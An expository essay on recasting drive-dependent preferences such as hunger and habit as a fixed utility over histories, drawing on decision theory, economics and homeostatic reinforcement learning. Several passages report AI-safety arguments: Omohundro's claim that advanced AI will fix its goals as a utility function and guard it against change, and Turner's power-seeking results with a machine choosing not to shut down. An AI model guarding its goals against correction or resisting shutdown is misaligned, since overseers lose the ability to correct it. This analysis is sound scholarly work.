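# Can drive-dependent preferences be recast as a fixed utility, and does the recasting matter?

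## What would it mean to recast drives as a fixed utility?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and wants affect its choices. An agent is anything that chooses, whether an animal, a person or a machine, and the standard theory gives each one a single, fixed set of wants. Hunger and tiredness do not easily fit this theory, because they change what an agent wants from one hour to the next. They are examples of drives, which are internal conditions that change how much an agent wants something and that events change in turn. An agent with drives has drive-dependent preferences, meaning that it ranks the same options differently at different levels of the drive. Recasting those preferences means replacing all these rankings with one fixed utility function, which assigns a number to every complete course of events the agent could live through.

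Suppose an agent must spend each hour either eating or resting. Its hunger starts at 1 and rises by 1 every hour. A meal returns hunger to its set point of zero, where the agent has no desire for food, and by the next hour hunger is 1 again. Eating is worth as much to the agent as its current hunger, while resting is always worth 2.5. The agent therefore prefers resting at hunger 1 and eating at hunger 4, although the food, the bed and its beliefs about both are the same.

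Describing the options more fully removes the reversal. If "food when fed" is worth 1 and "food when hungry" is worth 4, with rest in between, the agent keeps the same ranking all day and only the available options change. Decision theorists routinely redescribe options this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a shopper choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend, for whom lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The solution is to include the weather in the outcome, which becomes "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather".

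Unlike weather, hunger depends partly on the agent's own earlier choices, and this difference is important. "Food when hungry" is an option at hour 4 only if the agent went without food at hour 3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a standing objection to all such rewriting. If a theorist may redescribe the options whenever a preference looks inconsistent, then no preference can count as inconsistent, and the theory stops working as a standard of rationality. One reply is to restrict which differences between options may count. Hunger would pass any sensible restriction, since a meal does something different for a hungry body than for a full one. A theorist could rewrite the options just as easily for an agent whose ranking reversed on Tuesdays, but with much less justification.

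### Preference and expected utility

A preference is a ranking of options, and a utility function represents that ranking with numbers. Theorists use lotteries to measure how much better one option is than another. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would be equally happy with Bangkok for certain or a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The ticket's expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its chance. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, this is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok must also have utility 3/4. The choice of scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, and the traveller's choices are the same. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms always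 ranks them by expected utility in this way.

The same principle applies to the food-and-rest numbers. Suppose an agent at hunger 4 can either rest or search a cupboard that has an even chance of holding a meal, and finding it empty has a utility of 0. Searching has an expected utility of 2, against 2.5 for resting, so the agent rests. At hunger 6, searching has an expected utility of 3, so the agent searches. Drives therefore change an agent's choices among gambles as well as among certain outcomes.

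### End states, histories and foresight

A utility function can be defined over end states or over whole histories. An end-state utility depends only on the final state. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a model like this, in which an agent moves through a series of states and only the last one has any value. If the hungry agent is judged only by its hunger at the end of hour 4, eating in all four hours scores the same as resting for three and then eating. A history utility assigns a number to the complete sequence of situations, internal conditions and actions, so it can give those two histories different values.

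Whether utility depends on end states or whole histories affects what counts as a mistake. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, imagines someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they began with less money, which is a mistake if only end states matter. It need not be one if histories matter, because the traveller wanted the trip. One commenter on the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that human values in general concern whole histories, because people would prevent past suffering if they could.

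The simplest history utility for the food-and-rest agent adds up the value of each hour's choice. It shows a difference between agents that the hour-by-hour description does not. A myopic agent acts on its present drives and ignores how they will change, while a farsighted agent foresees the changes and plans over the whole history.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
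| Myopic | rest, 2.5 | rest, 2.5 | eat at hunger 3, worth 3 | rest, 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Farsighted | rest, 2.5 | rest, 2.5 | rest, 2.5 | eat at hunger 4, worth 4 | 11.5 |

The farsighted agent delays eating because a meal scores higher when the agent is hungrier. This seemingly perverse behavior comes from the function, which rewards the agent for satisfying hunger but does not penalize it for going hungry. If we subtract half a point per unit of hunger in every hour, the totals become 7 for eating at hour 3 and 6.5 for eating at hour 4, so the farsighted agent now eats when the myopic one does. Both functions match the original agent's valuation of each meal and each rest at the moment of choice. They differ only in how those moments add up, which the momentary preferences do not determine.

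Planners usually give later utility less weight than present utility. They multiply utility by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay, so a history is worth u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ and so on. At hour 3 in the version without a charge for hunger, eating now and resting next is worth 3 + 2.5δ, while resting now and eating next is worth 2.5 + 4δ. The agent therefore waits if δ is above 1/3 and eats at once if it is below. When δ is 0, only the present hour counts, so the agent is myopic.

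None of this makes the agent inconsistent over time. Dynamic consistency requires an agent's later preferences to match what it earlier wanted itself to choose at that point, and a fed agent can want itself to eat once it is hungry. People are often inconsistent, however. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to pick a snack for delivery in a week's time, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and then let them choose again a week later. Hungry people ordered more chocolate bars, crisps and nuts for the following week than people who had just eaten, though hunger today does not predict hunger next week. When the snacks arrived, participants took far more unhealthy ones than they had ordered.

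That last finding may have little to do with hunger. Read and van Leeuwen explain it by an extra discount, β, which applies to all payoffs except immediate ones. Suppose fruit yields 25 when eaten and 200 later, a chocolate bar yields 100 at each time, β is one half, and there is no other discounting. If the person chooses on the spot, the chocolate wins by 150 to 125. If they choose one period ahead, β applies to all the payoffs, and the fruit wins by 112.5 to 100. The person's choice changes even though their tastes stay constant, so a reversal over time is not by itself evidence of a drive.

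An agent that foresees such a reversal can plan around it. In the encyclopedia's retelling, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay. He therefore treats his later self as an obstacle and has himself tied to the mast. An agent with one history utility doesn't need to restrain itself this way, because its later choices maximize the same utility function as its earlier ones.

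### Diminishing returns and risk

Most people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150, although the gamble also averages $100. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the classic explanation to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that the utility of money is the logarithm of a person's total wealth. The logarithm is a concave function that keeps rising but more and more slowly, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a pattern called diminishing returns.

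Suppose the gamble determines the agent's entire wealth. The natural logarithms of 50 and 150 are 3.91 and 5.01, which average 4.46, the logarithm of about 86.60. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble, is therefore about $86.60. This is $13.40 below the gamble's average of $100, so the agent is risk-averse in resources, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. The shortfall arises because the utility curve bends. If utility rose in a straight line, the certainty equivalent would be $100. The agent's caution also depends on its wealth. For an agent that already has $1,000, an even chance of gaining or losing $50 has a certainty equivalent only about $1.25 below its average.

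Bernoulli's curve never goes flat, though, so his agent always wants another dollar a little. Satiation, the point at which more adds nothing, requires a curve that levels off. The food-and-rest agent reaches that point at hunger zero, where another meal is worth nothing to it. Its hunger drive also produces diminishing returns, since a meal at hunger 4 is worth 4 and a second one an hour later is worth 1, until the hunger returns.

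### Describing, building and self-revision

"Recasting" can refer to three quite different undertakings, and much of the disagreement about whether it matters comes from running them together.

It is often very easy to describe an existing agent by a history utility. Grace repeats an earlier observation that any behaviour maximises expected utility under some function; even a creature twitching on the ground can have a function that returns 1 for doing whatever it does. For the myopic eater, a theorist can award a point for each hour in which it eats at hunger 3 or above, or rests below that. Its actual history then scores four out of four, while the farsighted plan scores three. When gambles are involved, a history utility exists only if the agent's preferences meet some conditions. Where one exists, describing the agent by it cannot change any of the agent's choices, because the theorist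 fitted the function to those choices.

What we can learn about the agent from the description depends on what we take utility to be. Buchak separates formalists, who regard utility as only a convenient representation of preferences, from psychological realists, who think it corresponds to something in the agent, such as strength of desire. A formalist can accept the point-per-hour function, but a realist has reason to object, because the myopic eater is moved by its hunger at the time and nothing inside it counts points. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* makes the related point that an agent may act as if it first worked out probabilities and then picked the option with the highest expected value, without having separate parts that do either job.

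An engineer can also build an agent that computes a history utility and maximises it. The function is then a cause of the behaviour, so building it in can change what the agent does. An engineer who starts from the myopic eater and programs in the plain sum of hourly worths will get a machine that skips its meal at hour 3. Adding a penalty for hunger to the sum will produce a machine that eats on time, and the point-per-hour function would also reproduce the old behaviour over these four hours. An engineer can also get behaviour that responds to need without using a history utility. Millidge, Song and colleagues, in *Reward Bases*, model an animal that learns separate values for different rewards, such as food and water, and weights them by its needs at the moment of choice.

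An agent might do the recasting itself, through self-revision. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that sufficiently powerful AI systems will tend to do this. Designers may leave a system's goals buried in a complicated algorithm. But a system that can model the future effects of its actions will realise that its later versions will also modify themselves, and that it should make its present goals explicit if those modifications are to serve them. Omohundro expects it to write the goals as a utility function and then guard that function against change. He adds that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to exploitation. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy.

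This argument applies less clearly to an agent with drives, because preferring food when hungry and rest when fed is not circular. The argument also assumes some foresight, and a myopic agent, which doesn't consider its later versions, has no reason to revise itself. Most importantly, the argument doesn't settle which utility function the agent would write down. If the food-and-rest agent, at hunger 3, recorded that food is worth 3 and rest 2.5, it would eat every hour from then on, hungry or not. If it recorded the plain sum over histories, it would put off its meal. If it recorded its own habits, it would carry on as before. Self-revision can change an agent's choices at least as much as building can, and the agent makes the revision in whatever condition it is in at the time.

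An agent whose wants fade as it satisfies them seems likely to stop when it has enough and to prefer a modest sure gain to a large gamble. Some researchers therefore hope to make AI systems safer by giving them diminishing returns. Recasting an agent with drives as a maximiser of utility over histories could mean describing it as one, building it as one, or leaving it free to turn itself into one. Does each of these keep, weaken or remove the safety that diminishing returns seem to offer?

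## When does a fixed utility over histories exist?

Whether a fixed utility over histories exists depends on what it has to fit. Some utility always fits the choices an agent actually made. Some utility also always fits the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent could meet, including situations that never come up. The most demanding requirement is that a single function match the agent's preferences at every point it might reach, across all the options and gambles it could face there. Such a function exists only under certain conditions, and some agents with drives do not meet them.

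### Fitting choices and policies

A utility function over histories fits the agent's choices if it assigns 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other. Each action the agent took kept that history possible, and any alternative would have ruled it out, so every choice maximised expected utility. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a forum comment, extends the construction to every object in the universe, including things that choose nothing.

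A fixed utility over histories can also be fitted to any policy π. Let U(h) be 1 if every action in history h is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. Chance may lead the agent through many different histories, but each scores 1 as long as the agent follows π. Its expected utility is therefore 1, and no other policy can do better. The proof doesn't depend on which actions π prescribes, so it works for an agent with constant tastes, one that eats when hungry, or one that reverses its preferences every Tuesday.

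If the agent deviates from π once, this function scores every continuation 0, so the agent has no reason to return to π. Awarding a point for each step that matches π, as the point-per-hour function did for the myopic eater, fixes this, because following π after any deviation still earns the most from the remaining steps.

Neither function records how the agent feels about the histories it avoids. The 0-or-1 function assigns the same utility to a slightly late meal and to starvation if π rules out both.

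### Fitting preferences

Let n be a point in the agent's life and H(n) the set of complete histories that pass through it. These histories share a past, including the agent's hunger when it reaches n, and differ only in what happens afterward. At n the agent ranks lotteries over H(n). We want one function U such that, at every n, the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when the expected value of U is higher under p than under q.

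Such a function exists if and only if the agent meets two conditions. Its ranking at each point must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

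The rankings must also be dynamically consistent, which means that when the agent reaches n, it must prefer the same option, p or q, that it wanted at the outset to face there.

The proof that the conditions suffice starts by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to the agent's ranking at the outset, which yields a function U. Suppose the agent reaches n with probability α > 0 and otherwise faces the lottery r. If E is expected value, a plan that leads to p at n is worth αE(U|p) + (1 − α)E(U|r), and a plan that leads to q is worth αE(U|q) + (1 − α)E(U|r). The difference is α[E(U|p) − E(U|q)]. Since α is positive, the agent at the outset prefers p to q at n exactly when p has the higher expected utility. By dynamic consistency, the agent has the same preference at n, so U represents its preferences there. The same argument applies to any choice of n.

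Conversely, if a single U represents the agent's preferences everywhere, each ranking satisfies the axioms, because comparisons of expected values always do. Early and late rankings also agree, because both depend on the sign of the same difference in expected utility.

For the recasting to work, if the agent has its own utility function at n, that function must equal aU + b over the histories in H(n), for some positive a and some b. A drive such as hunger can therefore multiply all the stakes or shift every value by the same amount without preventing the recasting, but it cannot reorder histories that the agent has already ranked.

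The food-and-rest agent passes this test if it plans over the whole history, because the pairs of histories it compares at hunger 1 differ from those it compares at hunger 4.

### A shopper who fails

Suppose a shopper knows at nine in the morning that she will be hungry at noon. At nine, she values a noon salad at 6 and a noon cake at 4. At noon, hungry as she expected, she values the salad at 5 and the cake at 8.

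Both rankings concern the same two histories. U must assign the salad history the higher number to match her ranking at nine and the lower number to match her ranking at noon, so no single function can match both. Adding "while hungry" to the description of each lunch does not help, because her morning ranking already took into account that she would be hungry at lunch.

A utility still fits her policy, but it is a strange one. Suppose that at nine the shop will take a binding order for the salad for an extra pound, which she values at 1. At nine she values the salad at 6 without the fee and 5 with it, and the cake at 4. She foresees that without a binding order she will choose the cake at noon, so she pays. A utility that reproduces her policy must rank the salad with the fee above the cake, because she pays, and the cake above the salad without the fee, because she would choose the cake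 at noon. It must therefore rank the salad with the fee above the same salad without it. She would reject that ranking both at nine and at noon.

Not every change of mind is a failure of this kind. Suppose instead that she doesn't know how hungry she will be. With probability 0.7 her hunger is mild, and salad is worth 6 and cake 3. With probability 0.3 it is severe, and salad is worth 4 and cake 7. If she must order in advance, she orders salad, which has an expected value of 5.4 against 4.2 for cake. If she can revise the order at noon and turns out to be very hungry, she switches to cake. In the morning she would approve of this plan, because keeping the choice open raises her expected value to 6.3. Strack and Taubinsky argue that the reversals people commonly show do not rule out time consistency. A reversal of the earlier ranking with probability one would rule it out, but that pattern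 rarely appears in data.

### Plans that people abandon

Economists reached the consistency condition through the study of saving. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who chooses the best plan today will still follow it later, even if every expectation comes true. In his model a person at date τ values a plan at

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

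where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility of that moment and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the moment is. A person may value champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, which belongs in u and stays put. They may also value it more as the day gets closer, which belongs in λ and moves with the present.

Strotz proved that the person keeps to the plan, whatever the circumstances, only if λ falls by a constant proportion per unit of time. Suppose λ is 1 for this year, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after. Seen from 1956, consumption in 1957 counts 1.25 times as much as consumption in 1958. When 1957 arrives, it counts twice as much, so the person spends money they had meant to save. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the ratio is 2 from either date, so the person keeps to the plan.

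The part of Strotz's argument that matters most for drives is his generalisation, which lets u depend on past and future consumption in any way, provided that the present date τ does not appear in u. Hunger fits this description because it is a function of past meals. With constant proportional discounting, Φ at a later date is Φ at the earlier date multiplied by a positive constant, which is again the permitted rescaling. A person whose wants depend heavily on recent consumption can therefore plan as consistently as anyone else.

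Strotz saw two sensible responses for someone who expects to abandon their plans. They can bind themselves in advance, as he did by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine and giving up the interest, or they can choose the best plan among those they will carry out. He did not think either response revealed what the person really wanted. He compared the person to a line of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own view of how to divide it.

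### Does foresight restore a fixed ranking?

Hammond (1976), in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice*, studied the same problem without tying it to discounting. His best-known example is a potential addict. Before trying a drug, the person ranks trying it and stopping first, never trying it second, and addiction last. After trying it, they prefer to continue. A naive chooser ignores this change, tries the drug intending to stop, and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated chooser predicts the change and never tries the drug.

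The sophisticated chooser does better, but still has no single ranking of the three outcomes, because their choices form a cycle. If the supply will run out after one dose, they try the drug, choosing stopping over abstaining. If one dose makes addiction certain, they abstain, choosing abstaining over addiction. If they have already had a dose and can either stop or continue, they continue, choosing addiction over stopping. A theorist can still fit a history utility to this policy by recording in each history which options were open, but that utility will be as odd as the shopper's.

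A person's tastes may also change without changing their plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines cases in which the person never revises the original plan, and finds that such plans reduce the risk of exploitation. This consistency depends on which choices the person faces, so it is weaker than agreement between their earlier and later preferences.

### Habits and the long run

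A myopic agent makes no plan, but its behaviour may settle into a pattern that a fixed utility could reproduce. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker suggested in 1971 that once a person's tastes have adjusted to their purchases, their long-run demand generally comes from a long-run utility function. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, gave a counterexample and an exact condition. If habits depend linearly on past consumption and spending on each good rises linearly with the total budget, a long-run utility function exists if and only if the short-run utility behind the demand is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for each good.

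In a small additive example, someone spends 12 a week on artichokes and bread, which cost 1 each. If they buy a artichokes and b units of bread this week, and bought z artichokes last week, this week's utility is ½ ln(a − z/2) + ½ ln b. Because of the habit, they first buy half as many artichokes as last week, then divide the remaining money equally between the two goods. The table starts after a long spell of buying 6 of each.

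| | Artichokes | Bread | Utility that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 6 | 1.445 |
| Week 1 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.504 |
| Week 2 | 7.875 | 4.125 | 1.417 |
| Week 3 | 7.969 | 4.031 | 1.394 |
| Long run | 8 | 4 | 1.386 |

In the long run the person spends two thirds of the budget on artichokes, even if prices change. Someone with the fixed utility ⅔ ln a + ⅓ ln b would buy the same things. The long-run utility function therefore exists, and it ranks 8 artichokes and 4 bread above 6 of each. But by choosing what seemed best every time, the person ends up with less utility each week than they had at the start.

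This is why Pollak denied that such functions show what is good for anyone. In *The Intertemporal Cost of Living Index* (1975), he compared them to indifference curves that reproduce a whole market's demand without describing any person's welfare. He pointed out that people can acquire a taste for artichokes or cigarettes through a series of small increases in consumption, each of which they welcome. Pollak thought that anyone who would accept the small steps but refuse to make the whole change at once does not understand how their habits form.

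The table's comparison of utilities assumes a particular short-run utility function. Pollak noted that adding any function of last week's consumption to the short-run utility leaves every weekly choice unchanged. With a suitable bonus for past artichokes, the long-run position would have the higher utility. Momentary preferences don't determine whether to include this bonus, just as they didn't determine whether being hungry should itself lower the food-and-rest agent's utility.

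A person who foresees their habits has to answer the question, because they are choosing among whole histories. Pollak calls this rational habit formation, and it gives the person a utility function over lifetime consumption. In the artichoke example, a farsighted person who adds up the weekly utilities and barely discounts the future settles close to 6 of each. Pollak found no satisfactory lifetime utility for the naive version. Under one candidate, the person acts each period as if their present tastes will last forever, an assumption that repeatedly proves false.

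Von Weizsäcker (2013) later recovered part of his idea in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. He calls preferences adaptive if someone who prefers Paris while used to Berlin also prefers Paris once used to Paris. Under further assumptions, including continuity and a desire for more of every good, he proves that no series of felt improvements can lead such a person back to where they began. A fixed "quasi-utility" then ranks one way of living above another whenever felt improvements lead from the second to the first. He assumes that people would choose a path of such improvements over staying put, even knowing that their tastes will change. The artichoke buyer is a reason to doubt this assumption, since felt improvements lead that person from 6 of each towards a position they may like less.

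Hunger doesn't fit von Weizsäcker's definition, because eating makes people want food less for a while and so shifts their preferences away from what they have just had. He deals with this by measuring consumption over a day or longer, so that each period contains a full cycle of appetite and satiety. This is reasonable for a study of diets, but it leaves out the hour-by-hour choices that hunger influences.

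### Can a trader exploit changing drives?

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent where it started but with less money, even though it accepts each trade. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, saw this danger for people whose tastes shift away from whatever they have. Someone could lead them through a series of changes that each feel like an improvement but leave them no better off.

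Suppose an agent holds a voucher for a meal next Sunday, and a trader offers to swap it for a voucher for a night's rest, or to swap it back, for a penny each time. If the agent judges both vouchers by its present hunger, then each day it pays a penny after lunch to exchange the meal for the rest, and another before dinner to reverse the trade. After six days it has spent 12 pence and holds the voucher it started with.

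The fault here is in the agent's forecast. Its hunger on Sunday does not depend on whether it has just had lunch on Tuesday, and an agent that knew this would value each voucher the same before and after lunch. The trader also does not exploit the agent by selling it food when it is hungry and a bed when it is tired, because the agent gets a meal or a night's sleep each time it pays.

Foresight also stops the pump when the agent's preferences really conflict. Suppose that after lunch the agent sincerely wants to rest on Sunday, but before dinner it just as sincerely wants the meal. After lunch it can predict that its later self will pay to reverse any trade. It refuses to buy the rest voucher because it would end up with the meal voucher and two pence less. But it might pay several pence for a rest voucher that nobody can exchange. The conflict can therefore still cost money without a cycle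 of trades, as it does when the shopper pays an extra pound for a binding salad order.

Some writers use money pumps to argue, more contentiously, that rational agents must satisfy all the axioms. The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* disputes that every agent without a consistent utility function can be exploited. For example, an agent that cannot compare two options may protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* raises a similar doubt about independence, arguing that a trader can guarantee a profit from someone who violates that axiom only if the stated probabilities are correct. These doubts concern whether agents ought to satisfy the axioms. An agent that doesn't satisfy them still lacks a utility function that represents its preferences at every point.

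### If any behaviour fits, does the utility mean anything?

Coherence arguments hold that an agent will waste resources by its own standards unless it maximises expected utility. Some people concluded from this that advanced AI systems would pursue goals single-mindedly. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an agent with preferences over whole histories of the universe can behave in any way at all and still maximise utility.

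*Consequentialism & corrigibility* gives an example much like Grace's trip to Paris. A restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, and comes back to a kind they already had. If the customer enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, they are buying cheap entertainment, even though the swaps look like a money pump.

Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, proved that under certain conditions, most utility functions over states of the world favour actions that keep many options open. In 2021, he found that this tendency disappears for utility functions over complete sequences of actions and observations.

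Counting histories explains the difference. Suppose a machine first chooses to stay on or shut down, and then issues one of two commands at each of two further steps. If it stays on, each sequence of commands produces different observations. If it is off, the commands have no effect and it observes nothing. If histories contain only observations, there are four after staying on and one after shutting down. When we assign utilities independently at random, there is then a four in five chance that the best history is one where the machine stays on. If histories also include the commands, there are four after each choice, so the machine is equally likely to prefer staying on or shutting down.

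Turner's result shows that having a utility over histories does not by itself make an agent seek power. We can infer much less from it about any particular agent, because engineers do not choose an AI system's aims at random from all possible utilities over histories. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* accepts Shah's argument but still expects powerful systems to care a lot about distant future states.

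Grace gives another reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that an agent does best to assign consistent values to whatever it cares about and maximise the expected total. This puts pressure on an agent that already has aims and finds itself wasting resources. The shopper is under this pressure because the pound is a waste by her own standards at both nine and noon. But it gives her no guidance on whether to follow her morning preferences or her noon ones.

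John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), tried to limit redescription. His character Maurice would choose Rome over mountaineering, home over Rome, and mountaineering over home. Maurice can deny that these preferences are circular by saying that staying home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, and so differs from staying home after turning down Rome. Broome allows a theorist to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Whether Maurice is consistent then depends on whether the cowardice makes it rational to prefer one way of staying home to the other.

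By this standard, the shopper's odd utility is acceptable only if she has a reason to prefer the paid salad to the free one. She may have one, since eating a free salad with cake within reach takes willpower, and she might pay a pound to avoid the strain. Her preferences at nine and noon could then fit a single utility, but not if she simply wants different lunches at different times. Broome's rule restores some content to the theory, but it requires theorists to judge which preferences are reasonable, which expected utility was meant to avoid by requiring only consistency.

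The alternative is to restrict the form of the utility function. Requiring it to depend only on future states would rule out the restaurant customer, but also any agent that minds being hungry along the way. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers requiring the function to be simple, and objects that human values are complex. Requiring that humans can understand it doesn't work either, since an AI system that worked out the values of an octopus might be alien to us and still maximise a utility. The objection about simplicity is much weaker if we compare the function with the behaviour it has to explain. The policy-fitting function contains the entire policy, so it can never be simpler than the policy, whereas a function for human values could be very long and still be far shorter than a list of everything people would do.

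Restricting the form of the utility can rule out some patterns of behavior, as the food-and-rest agent shows. Over 24 hours the agent has 16,777,216 possible histories, and an unrestricted utility may give each one its own value. If the utility must instead be a sum over hours, with the value of eating depending only on current hunger and the value of resting always the same, at most 25 numbers determine it. Unless two actions tie, the agent's choice at any hour can then depend only on its hunger and the time remaining. No utility of this form would fit an agent that, at the same hour and at hunger 4, ate on days when it had already had two meals but rested on days when it had had one.

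A theorist could keep the form by adding a second drive that depends on earlier meals, and could go on adding drives until every choice fitted. To prevent this, the theorist has to list the drives beforehand and measure them by something other than the choices themselves, such as blood sugar or the hours since the last meal.

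## How does a drive become a reward to maximise?

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed the best-known theory of drives in 1943. In his theory, an unmet bodily need produces a drive, and the animal acts to reduce that drive. Food rewards a hungry rat because it makes the rat less hungry. Hull's drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s, but some facts did not fit. Animals eat and drink before they are short of anything. People work for money, which satisfies no bodily need by itself. Food that goes straight into a vein meets the body's need, yet animals do not learn to seek it.

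The theory also did not explain how an animal learns what to do about a drive. Reinforcement learning studies how agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, but it took the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) used Hull's idea to supply those rewards. Their *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) developed the model further.

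### Reward as a fall in drive

The model describes the body by a list of quantities, such as blood glucose and temperature, each with a set point. If hᵢ is the present level of one quantity and hᵢ* is its set point, the drive is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants. The drive is zero when every quantity is at its set point, and it grows as any of them moves away in either direction. The reward for an outcome is the resulting fall in drive, r = D(now) − D(next).

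Suppose food is the only need, its set point is 10, and n = 4 and m = 2, so that the drive is the square of the distance from 10. At level 4 the drive is 36. A meal that adds 2 lowers it to 16, for a reward of 20. A second meal of the same size is worth 12 and a third is worth 4. A fourth would overshoot the set point and be worth −4. The drive curve is steeper farther from the set point, so a meal is worth more to a deprived animal and returns diminish as it eats.

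The same curve makes the agent risk-averse about resources in a single choice. At level 4, three units of food for certain are worth 27, while an even chance of six units or none is worth 18.

One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If food is 3 below its set point and water is at its set point, a meal that ends the hunger gives a reward of 9. If water is instead 4 below its set point, the same meal gives only about 2.4. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

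These results require n to be larger than m, and m to be larger than 1, as the 2014 paper states. The 2011 paper prints the first inequality in reverse, as does a review of the theory, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025). With n = 3 and m = 6, the drive for a single need would be the square root of the distance. An animal four units short would then get a reward of 0.27 from the first unit of food and 1 from the last, the reverse of diminishing returns. If n equals m, the drive is the distance itself, and every unit up to the set point brings the same reward.

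### What the rewards add up to

Over three steps, an agent that adds up its rewards gets

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃.

Each drive in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The total of this telescoping sum is the first drive minus the last, whatever path connects them.

With a discount factor γ below 1, the drives in between no longer cancel. The total becomes

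(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂) − γ²D₃.

If the path ends at the set point, D₃ is zero. The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it maximises its reward by minimising the discounted sum of its future drives. This is Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem, and it holds for paths of any length that end at the set point. If a path stops short of the set point, the last drive counts as much as it would if the agent stayed at that level for ever.

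The table compares three paths from level 4 to a set point of 10, with the drive equal to the distance.

| Levels | Rewards | Total, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10, 10 | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 4, 4, 7, 10 | 0, 3, 3 | 6 | 5.13 |
| 4, 0, 10, 10 | −4, 10, 0 | 6 | 5 |

The discounted total is a history utility. Unlike the food-and-rest agent's plain sum, it doesn't favour putting off meals, because getting hungrier subtracts as much reward as the later meal adds back, and the loss comes first, so it is discounted less. The third path therefore scores lowest, even though it includes the most rewarding meal.

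Keramati and Gutkin argue that this explains why animals discount the future, since without discounting a path close to starvation is as good as any other. They compare the agent to a walker who wants to minimise the summed height of a walk over a hill, and they write that with equal weights this sum depends only on where the walk starts and ends. However, only the summed changes in height have this property. After the starting point, the drives in the table add up to 3, 9 and 10, so an agent that minimised this sum directly would choose the first path without any discounting. The need for discounting therefore comes from rewarding changes in drive instead of penalising its level.

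The factor 1 − γ acts as a penalty on each unit of remaining drive, and this penalty is small for a patient agent. Suppose the first path requires immediate effort that reduces its return by 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the agent still prefers this path because it leads the second by 0.57 before the effort is subtracted. At γ = 0.99, that lead is only 0.06, so the agent takes the second path and stays hungry for another step.

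The 2014 paper extends its results to every form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, but maximising discounted reward exactly matches minimising discounted drives only when the discount rate is constant. If the weights on successive rewards are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, an agent that maximises reward counts the next drive three times as heavily as the one after it, while an agent that minimises drives with the same weights counts it twice as heavily.

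### Acting before the need arises

An agent that maximises a sum of rewards may accept a higher drive now to avoid a larger one later, a behaviour Hull's theory could not explain. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with a 1980 experiment in which rats received a cue and then an injection of ethanol every day. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves before their temperature fell. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward learned to do the same, because early warming prevented a larger deviation after the injection.

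Yoshida and colleagues describe fever in similar terms. The body lets its temperature rise above the set point because the heat helps bring immune signals back to normal.

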